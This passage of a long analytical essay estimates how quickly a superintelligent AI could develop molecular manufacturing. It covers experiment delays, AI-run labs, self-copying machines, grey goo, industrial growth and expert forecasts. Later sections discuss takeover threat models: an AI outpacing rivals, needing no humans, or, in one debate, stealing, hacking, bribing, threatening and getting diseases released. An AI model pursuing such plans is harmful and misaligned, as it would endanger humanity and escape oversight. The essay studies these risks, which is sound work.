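These histories measure how long societies took, not how long the experiments took. The Wright brothers were bicycle makers who paid for the work themselves. The list gives 40 years for the atomic bomb, counting from Einstein's work on relativity, but physicists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938 and the first bombs followed in under seven years. That project also shows how much the choice of design matters. Its engineers trusted their uranium design enough to use it without a full test, but the plutonium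 design needed many trials and a full-scale test.

The blogger's figures for manufacturing are harder to dismiss. Even with all the specialised machinery in place, a new computer chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product, so an AI that needed a new chip for each round of experiments would get two to four rounds a year. Chemistry is quicker. Commercial laboratories can supply DNA within days, though chemists would probably need weeks to make a new molecular tool of 50 atoms.

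The essay that Yudkowsky answered makes a more general argument. An engineer's new circuit board often works the first time because every chip on it is already well understood, but nobody has yet made a catalogue of well-understood parts for molecular machines. The critic accepts that a superintelligence could learn from much less data than people need, but says it would still need some, and that experiments on unrelated subjects would not supply the right kind. Even Drexler's book has a passage that supports the need for data. Nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel, he writes, so engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample until it breaks.

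The critic expects an AI to need first-rate human laboratories for at least several more years, and lists developments that could change this over the coming decades. Two of them, more automated production and more research on nanomachines, have since advanced.

Parallel work also helps less when one fault in a machine hides another. Suppose a new machine has 20 hidden faults and each round of testing takes two weeks. If every part can be tested alone, the AI finds all 20 faults in the first round. If each fault stops the machine and hides the next, the AI needs 20 rounds, or 40 weeks, even with a thousand extra laboratories. An AI could save a lot of time by designing machines whose parts can be tested separately. It could also think harder and leave fewer faults, but it can't be sure before testing that none remain.

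### Limited returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, and beyond some point more intelligence doesn't help a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow. He names five things that could limit progress: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

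Amodei expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. This makes sense if research depends on successive rounds of experiments. More copies of an AI can pursue more projects at once, but each project still has a minimum length, because experiments take time and must be repeated an "irreducible" number of times.

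He also thinks that many past discoveries were held up by a missing idea rather than a missing experiment. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The same may be true of CBN Nano's inverted microscope, since researchers had used STMs and clean silicon for decades before the company turned the arrangement upside down.

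Molecular manufacturing would avoid some of the delays in biology but not others. Researchers would not have to wait for animals to grow or run clinical trials, and they can try a reaction with a microscope in minutes. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists the delays that biologists face. Approvals for research on people and animals can take many months, but they would not apply to atoms on silicon. Failed experiments, slow deliveries of instruments and waiting lists for shared equipment would still cause delays. Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speed-up in biology also depends on most discoveries there being independent of each other, while each step towards a first factory depends on earlier ones. If the tenfold speed-up did carry over, a 30-year programme would take three years.

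Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their argument, which divides progress into four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use them, and adapting organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and experience from later stages feeds back into earlier ones. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades.

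The slow spread of products would delay the benefits of molecular manufacturing more than its invention, because a small team, or an AI with its own laboratory, could invent it without the public adopting anything. The AI would still need to learn by doing, since the internet has so little on mechanosynthesis. But it would probably learn faster than self-driving cars do, because a mistake on the road can kill someone, while a failed step under a microscope usually wastes a few minutes and some silicon.

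### What AI-run laboratories have done

*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that operates an STM at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The AI drags carbon monoxide molecules across copper at about 10 kelvin. One program finds the molecules in the microscope's image, another assigns each to a target, and a third chooses the voltage, the current and the speed of the needle. The third program learns from a score after every move, with up to 10 points for bringing a molecule closer to its target and 100 for getting it there.

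Their largest structure has 37 molecules, arranged so that the electrons between them behave as they do in graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), building it took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or about 24 moves and 40 minutes per molecule. Eigler and Schweizer took about 38 minutes per atom when they wrote "IBM" in 1990, so the AI was no faster than two physicists 36 years earlier, though the tasks were different and the comparison is rough. But in SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough in Nanotechnology Shatters Limits of Precision* (2025), Oliver Hofmann of Graz University of Technology says that a person now needs a few minutes to place one simple molecule.

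The AI mainly saved people's time, because it could work through the night, but it still needed help. At times the needle's tip changed shape and molecules began to move the wrong way, so an operator had to stop the run, repair the tip and start again. A new tip also meant retraining the program. *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), which used AI to arrange silver atoms, had already identified tip changes as a concern. CBN Nano's method might be easier to automate, since it gives operators a fresh tip of known structure whenever they need one.

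One delay at Oak Ridge is a small example of the surprises titotal had in mind. Copper atoms on this surface are 0.254 nanometres apart, but the microscope's measurements implied 0.226. The team found the error by arranging a few molecules by hand, then corrected the design and began again. No theory could have predicted that instrument's error, although a careful designer would have known to check for one.

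The project also gives some support to the idea that knowledge can replace trials. *Autonomous Single-Molecule Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Ramsauer, Simpson and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier program that trained at the microscope and needed about 2,250 attempts to learn to control a single molecule. The Oak Ridge team trained its program on recorded moves first, and built in the directions along which molecules slide most easily across copper. When the program built its first small structure, its scores stopped rising after about 120 moves. The two programs had different jobs, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

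Other automated laboratories have gained more speed. In December 2026, Global Times' *China achieves ‘AI-made’ quantum heterostructures* described a robot that stacks sheets of graphene at precise angles, which usually takes a skilled person with a microscope. It made about 100 stacks in 200 hours. Of 16 finished devices that the team measured, nine became superconductors, carrying current without resistance. Laboratories in this field still depend on very pure crystals from one Japanese institute, and faster robots do not speed up that supply.

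At Argonne National Laboratory, a robotic laboratory called Polybot runs whole rounds of experiments by itself. According to AZoM's *Autonomous System Creates Tailored Polymers Using Inverse Design*, AI first collects recipes from published papers and predicts which ingredients will give a polymer (a long-chain molecule) the wanted property. Robots then make, purify and measure the polymer, and the results improve the next prediction. An older system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which makes thin films, saves time by analysing one sample while it makes the next, according to the laboratory's *Researchers harness AI for autonomous discovery and optimization of materials*.

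AI can also reduce the number of candidates before laboratory work begins. WashU's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (2026) describes a chemistry group that used simulations to narrow about 4,000 possible changes to a family of porous crystals to 10 promising materials for collecting water from air. The next step is to make them, and the group's leader, Zhiling Zheng, says most chemists care more about making materials than about predictions. The AI had also learned from a large literature on these crystals, and no comparable literature exists for molecular machines.

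These results make the tenfold speed-up in the model look plausible. A microscope that runs day and night works 168 hours a week instead of about 40, or about four times as long. If the AI also chose its tests well enough to cut their number by a factor of 2.5, the total speed-up would be about tenfold. The two gains might not fully multiply, and neither shortens the wait for materials. A 700-fold speed-up would need a much bigger change, such as an AI that gets nearly everything right the first time.

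Some researchers are unsure that gains like these will add up across a whole field. In *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), MIT FutureTech calls itself "cautiously ambivalent" about predictions like Amodei's. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, question the common assumption that adding AI to every stage of research will greatly speed up science.

CBN Nano's published work suggests that preparing for experiments takes much longer than running them. Its 351 attempts to place carbon on prepared silicon would have taken a little over a week of continuous work, even at half an hour each. Before that, the company spent years designing and making the molecules, building the instrument and learning to prepare the surfaces. A faster microscope would have saved very little of that time. An AI could have shortened the design work, and perhaps avoided some of the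 mistakes along the way, but chemists would still have had to make each new molecule.

### Estimating the delay for one technology

Few people have tried to turn this dispute into an estimate. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed that researchers choose one technology, define it exactly, and state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. Researchers would then estimate how long the work would take, and repeat the estimate with different assumptions.

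Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of how an economy with abundant robot labour could build solar power. Others have worked out detailed engineering routes to future technologies, including molecular manufacturing, but haven't said what AI would change. Many forecasts of AI's effects are about economic growth, which is a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive.

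Epoch AI argues that an estimate for lesser AIs is useful even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop molecular manufacturing in a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't do it, the estimate would at least show which step stopped them, and the debate could then focus on whether greater intelligence would help with that step.

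On the hard path, which starts from CBN Nano's carbon chains, the builders would have to complete five stages: close a ring of carbon atoms, build upwards, free a part from the silicon, make a part that moves, and build an arm. Suppose each stage takes ten redesigns, and making and testing a new molecular tool for each redesign takes three weeks. The work then takes 150 weeks, or about three years. If an AI needs only two redesigns per stage, the work takes 30 weeks. If the AI can also get each new tool made and tested in three days, the work takes about a month.

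Every number in this example is a guess, but most could be improved. Chemists know roughly how long it takes to make a new molecule of a given size. CBN Nano knows how many versions of its tools it tried before one worked, though it hasn't published the number. The number of redesigns a superintelligence would need is much harder to estimate, and it affects the result most. The example also ends with a single arm, so it leaves out the work of turning that arm into a machine that can copy itself.

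## How fast could it grow, and does the risk from AI depend on it?

A single working arm would make almost nothing. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A microscope probe that placed two of them every 100 seconds, a fast pace by today's standards, would need about 8 × 10¹⁶ years to place them all, almost six million times the age of the universe.

Output depends on a huge number of arms. Existing factories might supply them, since chip factories already print billions of tiny parts at once, but printing does not put each atom in a chosen place. The scenarios in which an AI reaches industrial scale within days rely on machines that build more machines.

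The time a machine takes to copy itself depends on its size and speed. The same probe would need decades to build Drexler's simplest assembler, but an arm placing a million atoms a second would need 20 seconds.

### Eighty doublings

If a stock of machines has mass M₀ at the start and doubles every T, its mass after a time t is

M = M₀ × 2^(t/T).

Growing to a million tonnes takes about 80 doublings from a single machine with the mass of a bacterium, but only 20 from a tonne of machines.

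| Doubling time | From a trillionth of a gram to a million tonnes | From a tonne to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3 days | 20 hours |
| 1 day | 80 days | 20 days |
| 1 month | 6.7 years | 20 months |
| 1 year | 80 years | 20 years |

People could easily overlook a few kilograms of machines, so the last column shows roughly how long people would have to respond. After half of the 80 doublings, the machines would together weigh only about a gram.

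The starting mass matters much less than the doubling time. A first machine a thousand times heavier would save only about ten doublings. Faulty copies also matter surprisingly little. If only half of the copies worked, the stock would grow by 50 percent each round instead of doubling, and reaching the million tonnes would take 137 rounds instead of 80. But if the average machine wore out before making one working copy, the stock would shrink.

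### How thin a solar-powered machine has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines that double every hour and live on sunlight and air. Sunlight is spread thinly, so it would be hard for anything bulky to do both.

Picture the machines as a layer of thickness h covering the ground. Doubling the layer means building as much material again, so

T = ρhE/P,

where ρ is the density of the material, E is the energy needed to build each kilogram and P is the power the layer collects from each square metre. Take a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre and 100 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's estimate for chemistry that makes no special effort to save energy. Sunlight at a good site averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A layer that used a tenth of it would double in about an hour if it was 0.4 thousandths of a millimetre thick, in 28 hours at a hundredth of a millimetre,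 and in almost four months at one millimetre.

Better light collectors would shorten these times, and so would chemistry that wastes less energy. But turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes about 33 megajoules per kilogram by any method, so wasting less energy can cut the times by two thirds at most.

Hourly doubling on sunlight is therefore possible for dust or a very thin film, but not for a solid block of machinery. To add the last half a million tonnes in an hour, the machines would need about 14 terawatts, roughly three-quarters of all the power people use today. At 20 watts per square metre, they would have to cover an area larger than France. A compact factory could double faster than the sunlight falling on it allows only if it had another source of power.

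### What would limit grey goo

The fear of grey goo goes back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which warned that self-copying machines might reduce the living world to dust in days. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made a first attempt to calculate how fast this could happen. (Ecophagy means eating the environment.)

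He estimated that the smallest replicator able to digest living matter would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed them down, its descendants could convert all life on Earth in about two hours. The wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from one starting point, but many starting points would remove that limit. A shortage of sulphur could also make copying up to 41 times slower, because existing designs for diamondoid machines contain up to 8 percent sulphur and living things contain only about 0.2 percent. A designer could probably use less sulphur.

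Heat is a much tighter limit. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the machines would give off so much heat that a fast takeover would burn or boil their food. Freitas calculated that if they warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, the last doubling would take about 20 months. He thought people would easily notice this warming, and that faster machines would run hotter and be detected sooner.

Freitas's estimate of 20 months is probably too long. He multiplied the mass of all living things by 100 megajoules per kilogram, which gives five times the energy that burning them all would release. But 100 megajoules is the energy needed to build a kilogram of machine, and by his own figures there is only enough carbon to turn about 23 percent of that mass into machines. Half of those machines would already exist before the last doubling. Counting only the half built during the last doubling reduces the heat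 about ninefold, and that doubling then takes about ten weeks.

Freitas also considered machines that float in the air, run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Ultraviolet light would break their chemical bonds, so he gave each one a thick graphite shield. The smallest that could keep copying itself had a radius of 275 nanometres, and its shield made up about 99 percent of its volume. The population would double in well under an hour. If it started from one machine, it would dim the sunlight by 1 percent after 1.85 days and block most of it three and a half hours later. After that the machines would shade each other, so growth would stop being exponential, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

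Yudkowsky and Soares cite this paper in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, but correct one of its assumptions. Freitas had followed *Nanosystems* in assuming that a single radiation strike disables a machine. That was a cautious assumption for Drexler's purposes, but it made Freitas's replicators heavier and slower than they needed to be. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat his result as a middling estimate, and suggest that replicators might consume the living world in three hours or in thirty days, but almost certainly not in three years.

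By Freitas's formulas, unshielded airborne machines would darken the sky in about 11 hours instead of two days, although particles that small absorb light poorly. But his heat limit does not depend on shielding. To consume all living things in three hours without boiling the water in them, the machines would have to waste about a hundred times less energy than Freitas thought likely, or at least ten times less with the smaller heat total. He knew of no design that efficient. The supplement also says that the airborne machines would consume the entire biosphere while they darkened the sky, but Freitas's two-day estimate covers only the darkening.

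These limits give little protection against an AI trying to build factories. Freitas found that if the machines' total mass doubled every 100 seconds, heat would begin to slow them only at about 50 million tonnes. That is 50 times the million tonnes in the table, and far more machinery than an AI would need to stop depending on people.

His reassurance about defence also depends on who has the technology. He concluded that people could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond, and he proposed infrared satellites to watch for hot spots. But the response relies on defensive nanomachines as sophisticated as the attacking ones. For the airborne case, he calculated that 88,000 tonnes of defensive machines could sweep the whole atmosphere with fine nets in about a day. If an AI were the first to develop molecular manufacturing, nobody else would have those machines, and early detection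 would be much less useful.

### Factories that cannot forage

Drexler later tried to separate molecular manufacturing from grey goo. In 2004 he published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" with Chris Phoenix, who had designed the primitive nanofactory. According to Drexler (2004) in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, its message is that systems that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. He complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from more serious questions, including competition between countries.

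They distinguish two abilities that people often treat as one. A factory can make the parts of another factory when someone supplies it with instructions, purified chemicals and power. A free-living replicator also has to find and digest its own raw materials, carry its own instructions and protect itself outdoors. This extra equipment makes it larger, slower and harder to design. The number of factories can double just as a population of replicators does, but this growth stops when the supplies stop.

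This makes fast growth more plausible, because designers can leave out the hardest parts. It also removes the accident that grey goo originally described. However, an AI could run the factories deliberately, and the safeguard would then depend on whether people could cut off its supplies. If the factories need purified chemicals, the AI depends on the plant that makes them. To become independent of human industry, as in the fast scenarios, the AI would need either machines that can gather their own raw materials or control of enough ordinary industry to supply the factories.

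### An industrial explosion without nanotechnology

A whole economy of ordinary machines can also copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Very small machines, which are faster to build, take over only in the third stage.

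Forethought estimates that at first the number of robots would double about once a year. One way to get this figure is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing adds value each year worth roughly half of its buildings and equipment, so it could replace itself in about two years, or sooner if it ran day and night under better management. The other way is to calculate how long a robot would take to earn back its price. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months, but building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to around a year.

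Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If it took three doublings each time, starting from one doubling a year, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. On this pattern, industry would be doubling every few weeks in under six years. Forethought puts the shortest eventual doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence by themselves, since nobody knows whether they carry over to machines.

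Damon Binder, a physicist by training, has worked from engineering instead. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse, he concludes that an economy with free labour and existing production methods could double about once a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder (2026) then asks how far better technology would shorten that time, starting with energy, the slowest part of the economy to reproduce itself. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough.

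His panel is a plastic film that a machine rolls out on the ground and staples down. It takes about 4.1 megajoules per square metre to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours. Cables and converters raise that to 1.7 days. With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, it takes about 10 days. After he adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time that materials spend in furnaces and factories, the shortest possible doubling time for the full system is about 16 days. Across all his designs it stays between about ten days and a month, even if every link in the supply chain adds a delay of twelve days.

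The design includes parts that nobody has made at scale, and the battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Iodine and caesium would run short at about 100 terawatts, a few doublings beyond present world power, unless engineers found substitutes. Binder's figure is also an upper limit on how fast one sector could grow. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but robots, vehicles and computer chips might not. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

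Binder leaves molecular manufacturing out of the calculation but discusses what it would change. Batteries made by nanomachines would still store energy in chemical bonds, and their cables would still have electrical resistance. If the machines had to store power overnight and send it long distances, they would double in weeks, like the robot economy. If they could do everything in one place, only the thickness of the solar collector would matter, and Binder cannot rule out doubling in several days.

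Molecular manufacturing might shorten the doubling time from weeks to days, and to hours for machines thin enough to exist as dust or film. It can also start small, whereas the robot economy has to begin with mines, smelters and factories. People would notice these and own most of them.

### What a short lead is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the first AI to get molecular manufacturing were only months ahead, it could use that time to destroy every competitor, human or AI. Whether they are right depends mainly on how long the machines take to double their total mass. If two rivals start with machines of the same mass and grow at the same rate, but one starts three months earlier, the doubling time determines how many times more mass the earlier one has.

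| Doubling time | Size of the leader's stock compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 1 day | more than 10²⁷ times |
| 16 days | about 50 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times |

At one doubling a day, the leader would have passed a million tonnes before the rival had built its first machine, but at one doubling a year, the rival would hardly be behind. If a whole economy could double every 16 days, a three-month lead would be a large advantage even without molecular manufacturing, though the leader would need a large industry to begin with. The table also assumes that nobody interferes. A factory is much easier to bomb or cut off from power when it covers a large area and takes months to grow.

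Forethought says fast growth could give a country ahead in AI and robotics a decisive economic and military advantage. It says fast growth could also allow AI systems to overthrow humanity sooner, because many of the ways they could do so depend on controlling new physical infrastructure.

### Could an AI do without people?

An AI that wiped out humanity while it still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would lose the power and chips it depends on. Ajeya Cotra, who expects superhuman AI agents to invent molecular nanotechnology, therefore proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone, meaning that an AI population could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about when that might happen. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives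 it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Most of their disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks robot hands are far less capable than human hands and that robots break down too often to be economical. He expects 10 to 20 years between the first robot that can do everything a person can and hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones. Cotra thinks the main limit on robots is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee also doubts that AI systems would have the practical knowledge they need. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating chip production would be so profitable.

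She also raises a second path, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work that produces small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. She finds it hard to give this path a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably work something out, but thinks it might take decades. Molecular manufacturing therefore matters to this argument mainly because it would let an AI skip the manual work, spare parts and supply chains that make Lee expect a long wait.

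Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to their book that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument", and that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology could give the AI an immediate victory. The book's takeover story deliberately avoids giving the AI a general ability to build with atomic precision. They still expect a real superintelligence to have an overwhelming technological advantage, from nanotechnology or something at least as powerful.

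Some critics think much more depends on it. In an online debate about how fast AI could take over, one participant argued that much of the risk depends on the assumption that a superintelligence could make logistics trivial. Wars and factories need long supply lines, and Drexler's machines would remove most of that need by using whatever was around them. The participant accepted that such machines might be possible, but thought developing them would take at least a year of real experiments. Until then, an escaped AI would have little to run on outside the big data centres, and people would have time to catch it or bargain with it. Methods for controlling untrustworthy AI would be much more likely to work.

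Another participant disagreed, arguing that even if exotic nanotechnology is impossible, an AI could steal or earn money, break into computer systems around the world, and hire, persuade, bribe or threaten people to do what it wanted. It might also get people to release engineered diseases. After a collapse, a single AI with a solar panel and two robots could gather more chips and panels from abandoned buildings, repair its robots and rebuild over many years. Solar panels last about 30 years, so the AI would not have to hurry.

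The critic answered that the power grid would fail within about two weeks and take the AI's other projects with it. That objection is strong against an AI that depends on large data centres, but it doesn't apply to one that runs on a few chips and its own solar panels. The dispute therefore depends as much on how much computing a superintelligence needs as on nanotechnology. A weakness of the rebuilding plan is that nobody has shown that two robots could keep themselves repaired for years, let alone build a chip factory. An AI that could wait would also have less reason to risk attacking early.

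The two participants disagreed less than they seemed to. The critic agreed that AI could take over eventually, and said the hard part was automating enough of the economy that humans were no longer needed. On that view, slow molecular manufacturing would leave an AI needing people for years. People would then have more chances to notice a problem and act on it, though they might not do so. Cotra expects companies to automate mines, power stations and chip factories because it is profitable, so people could end an AI's dependence on them even without nanotechnology.

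## What do experts and forecasters expect?

Experts disagree about whether molecular manufacturing is possible and, if so, when it will arrive. British academies reviewed the idea in 2004, an American academy in 2006 and a charitable foundation in 2015. There are also numerical forecasts from a few researchers and some very small prediction markets. Nearly all of these judgments concern how fast people would develop the technology, not how fast a superintelligence would.

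### Three reviews

In a 2004 report on nanotechnology, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering wrote that they had found "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed research, and no interest in them among mainstream scientists or companies. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), only two pages of the report discuss the subject. Those pages cite the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Drexler and Phoenix, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist.

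In *Engines of Distortion* (2005), Drexler complained that the report "twice misstates my views", citing publications in which he had written the opposite. He was partly responsible for the confusion. *Engines of Creation* uses the phrase "universal assembler" in a section heading, although the book also explains that assemblers could not build everything. Open Philanthropy thought the two academies were mostly criticising the idea of a machine that can make anything, and was unsure whether their criticism applied to the factories in *Nanosystems*.

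The US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, devoted four pages of *A Matter of Size* (2006) to molecular manufacturing. The report was the first of the reviews of the National Nanotechnology Initiative that Congress had ordered every three years. The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but found them hard to judge, because scientists usually study what exists and engineers usually design what they can build soon, while Drexler had worked out what might be possible one day. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions the machines he proposed could carry out, or their error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the abstract models to real demonstrations.

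Open Philanthropy called its 2015 review a shallow investigation. Its researcher Nick Beckstead, who had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford, interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone. The review summarizes opinion and does not try to settle the technical arguments. The interviewees generally thought some form of molecular manufacturing was possible in principle, and none suggested that the exchange between Drexler and Smalley had settled the matter.

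They disagreed more about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought people might develop a version powerful enough to change society within a decade, given enough money and an agreed plan. Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone expected it to take longer. All of them thought a sudden advance would be very unlikely to surprise someone who followed the field closely, unless a government developed the technology in secret.

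Open Philanthropy's review considered AI only as something that molecular manufacturing might affect. Drexler estimated that molecular manufacturing could cut the power needed for computing by a factor of roughly a million, which would make AI much cheaper to run. The review lists molecular manufacturing's effect on AI as a topic for future research, but not AI's effect on the development of molecular manufacturing, which is the subject of every fast scenario.

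### Forecasts in numbers

Researchers who study catastrophes once ranked molecular manufacturing among the greatest dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference for the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
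|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Survey respondents rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as tied for the most likely cause of extinction. The survey did not ask when the technology would arrive, but the typical respondent gave a 25 percent chance that nanotechnology weapons would kill a million people by 2100. Since the weapons would have to exist first, that respondent must have thought there was at least a 25 percent chance of their being developed by then.

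Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Phoenix and a colleague also gave a talk on molecular manufacturing at the conference, which may have raised the figures. And because the survey listed weapons and AI separately, it had no category for an AI that develops the weapons.

Interest had faded by 2022, when researcher Ben Snodin counted the equivalent of at most half a full-time person working on the subject among people concerned with humanity's long-term future. Snodin, who had spent the equivalent of about nine months on it himself, estimated a 1 to 2 percent chance that "advanced nanotechnology" would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. He defined advanced nanotechnology as nanoscale machinery that can quickly turn small molecules into many kinds of cheap, very good products. Transformative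 AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

For the case in which AI does come first, Snodin multiplied three guesses:

16% (transformative AI arrives by 2040) × 50% (the technology is possible) × 40% (someone then develops it before 2040) ≈ 3%.

Adding the two cases gave him 4 to 5 percent, though he called the numbers "very made up and not stable". Someone certain that transformative AI will arrive before 2040 would replace the 16 percent with 100 and get 20 percent. Someone who expects it within a year or two should probably go higher still, because Snodin's 40 percent also covers cases in which AI arrives in the late 2030s, with little time left before 2040.

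Snodin was also unsure whether the technology is possible at all, and his estimate of the probability moved between 20 and 70 percent. Perhaps no suitable arrangement of atoms exists for some essential part, or perhaps the machines would work but cost too much to maintain. His median date was 2110, assuming the technology is possible. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson's 2013 guess that it would take 100 to 300 years.

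One reader called even Snodin's estimate of 1 to 2 percent astonishingly high, because no research programme seemed on track to develop the technology by 2040 and nobody stood to make money from trying.

Forecasting websites give much higher numbers. At the end of 2024, the 19 forecasters who had answered the Metaculus question *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* gave a 24 percent chance by 2030, 56 percent by 2040 and 77 percent by 2050. But the technology could be proven feasible long before anyone builds a factory.

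Several questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, use Snodin's definitions. He calls any system of atomically precise machines that assembles small molecules into useful products "core" manufacturing. A "complex" system is also stiff and fast, works in a vacuum, and makes products of many sizes. A "consequential" system is a complex one that makes its own weight in product every three days for at most $1,000 a kilogram. Each definition is stricter than the last, so its probability should be lower.

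Traders on Manifold hardly distinguish between basic and advanced atomically precise manufacturing. In November 2025, *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* gave core systems, the crudest kind, a 14 percent chance. In May 2026, *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, which concerns cheap mass production, stood at 13 percent. Together, these prices imply that anyone who builds the crudest machine by 2030 will almost certainly have cheap mass production by then too. For 2040, traders gave the more advanced goal the higher probability. *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 41 percent in May 2026, but *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* had stood at 45 percent a year earlier. Opinions may have changed in between,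 but the likelier explanation is that none of these markets had more than 19 traders, and few people bother to correct a price when they have to wait many years to be paid.

One market, Manifold's *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take*, directly addresses the AI scenario. It forecasts the number of days from the first superintelligence to the first general-purpose assembler. It defines superintelligence fairly modestly, as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

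| Time after superintelligence | Chance |
|---|---|
| Up to a week | 4% |
| 8 days to 6 months | 4.5% |
| 6 months to a year | 51% |
| One to two years | 9% |
| More than two years | 30% |
| Assembler impossible, or built before superintelligence | 1.5% |

In this market, Yudkowsky's timeline of a week has a 4 percent chance, and Cotra's of a year or two looks about right. But the market had only ten traders, and one confident bet could have produced the spike at six months to a year. The last row is also hard to believe because it leaves at most a 1.5 percent chance that an assembler is impossible. Snodin, who had studied the question, put the chance that the broader technology he considered is impossible at 30 to 80 percent.

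### How earlier predictions turned out

In 1996 two entrepreneurs connected with the Foresight Institute, James Von Ehr and Marc Arnold, offered $250,000 to the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a working nanoscale computing device. Thirty years later, Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* still lists the prize as unclaimed. Freitas's 2001 forecast for machines like his artificial red blood cell has five years left, and nobody is close to building one. GiveWell reports that in 2014 Moriarty was extremely sceptical of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that advanced molecular manufacturing would be available in the 2030s.

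Drexler was more careful in January 2015, when he told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though a well-organised and properly focused effort might achieve them in that time. Nobody built a nanofactory in those ten years, but nobody made an effort on the scale he had in mind either, so his conditional forecast remains untested.

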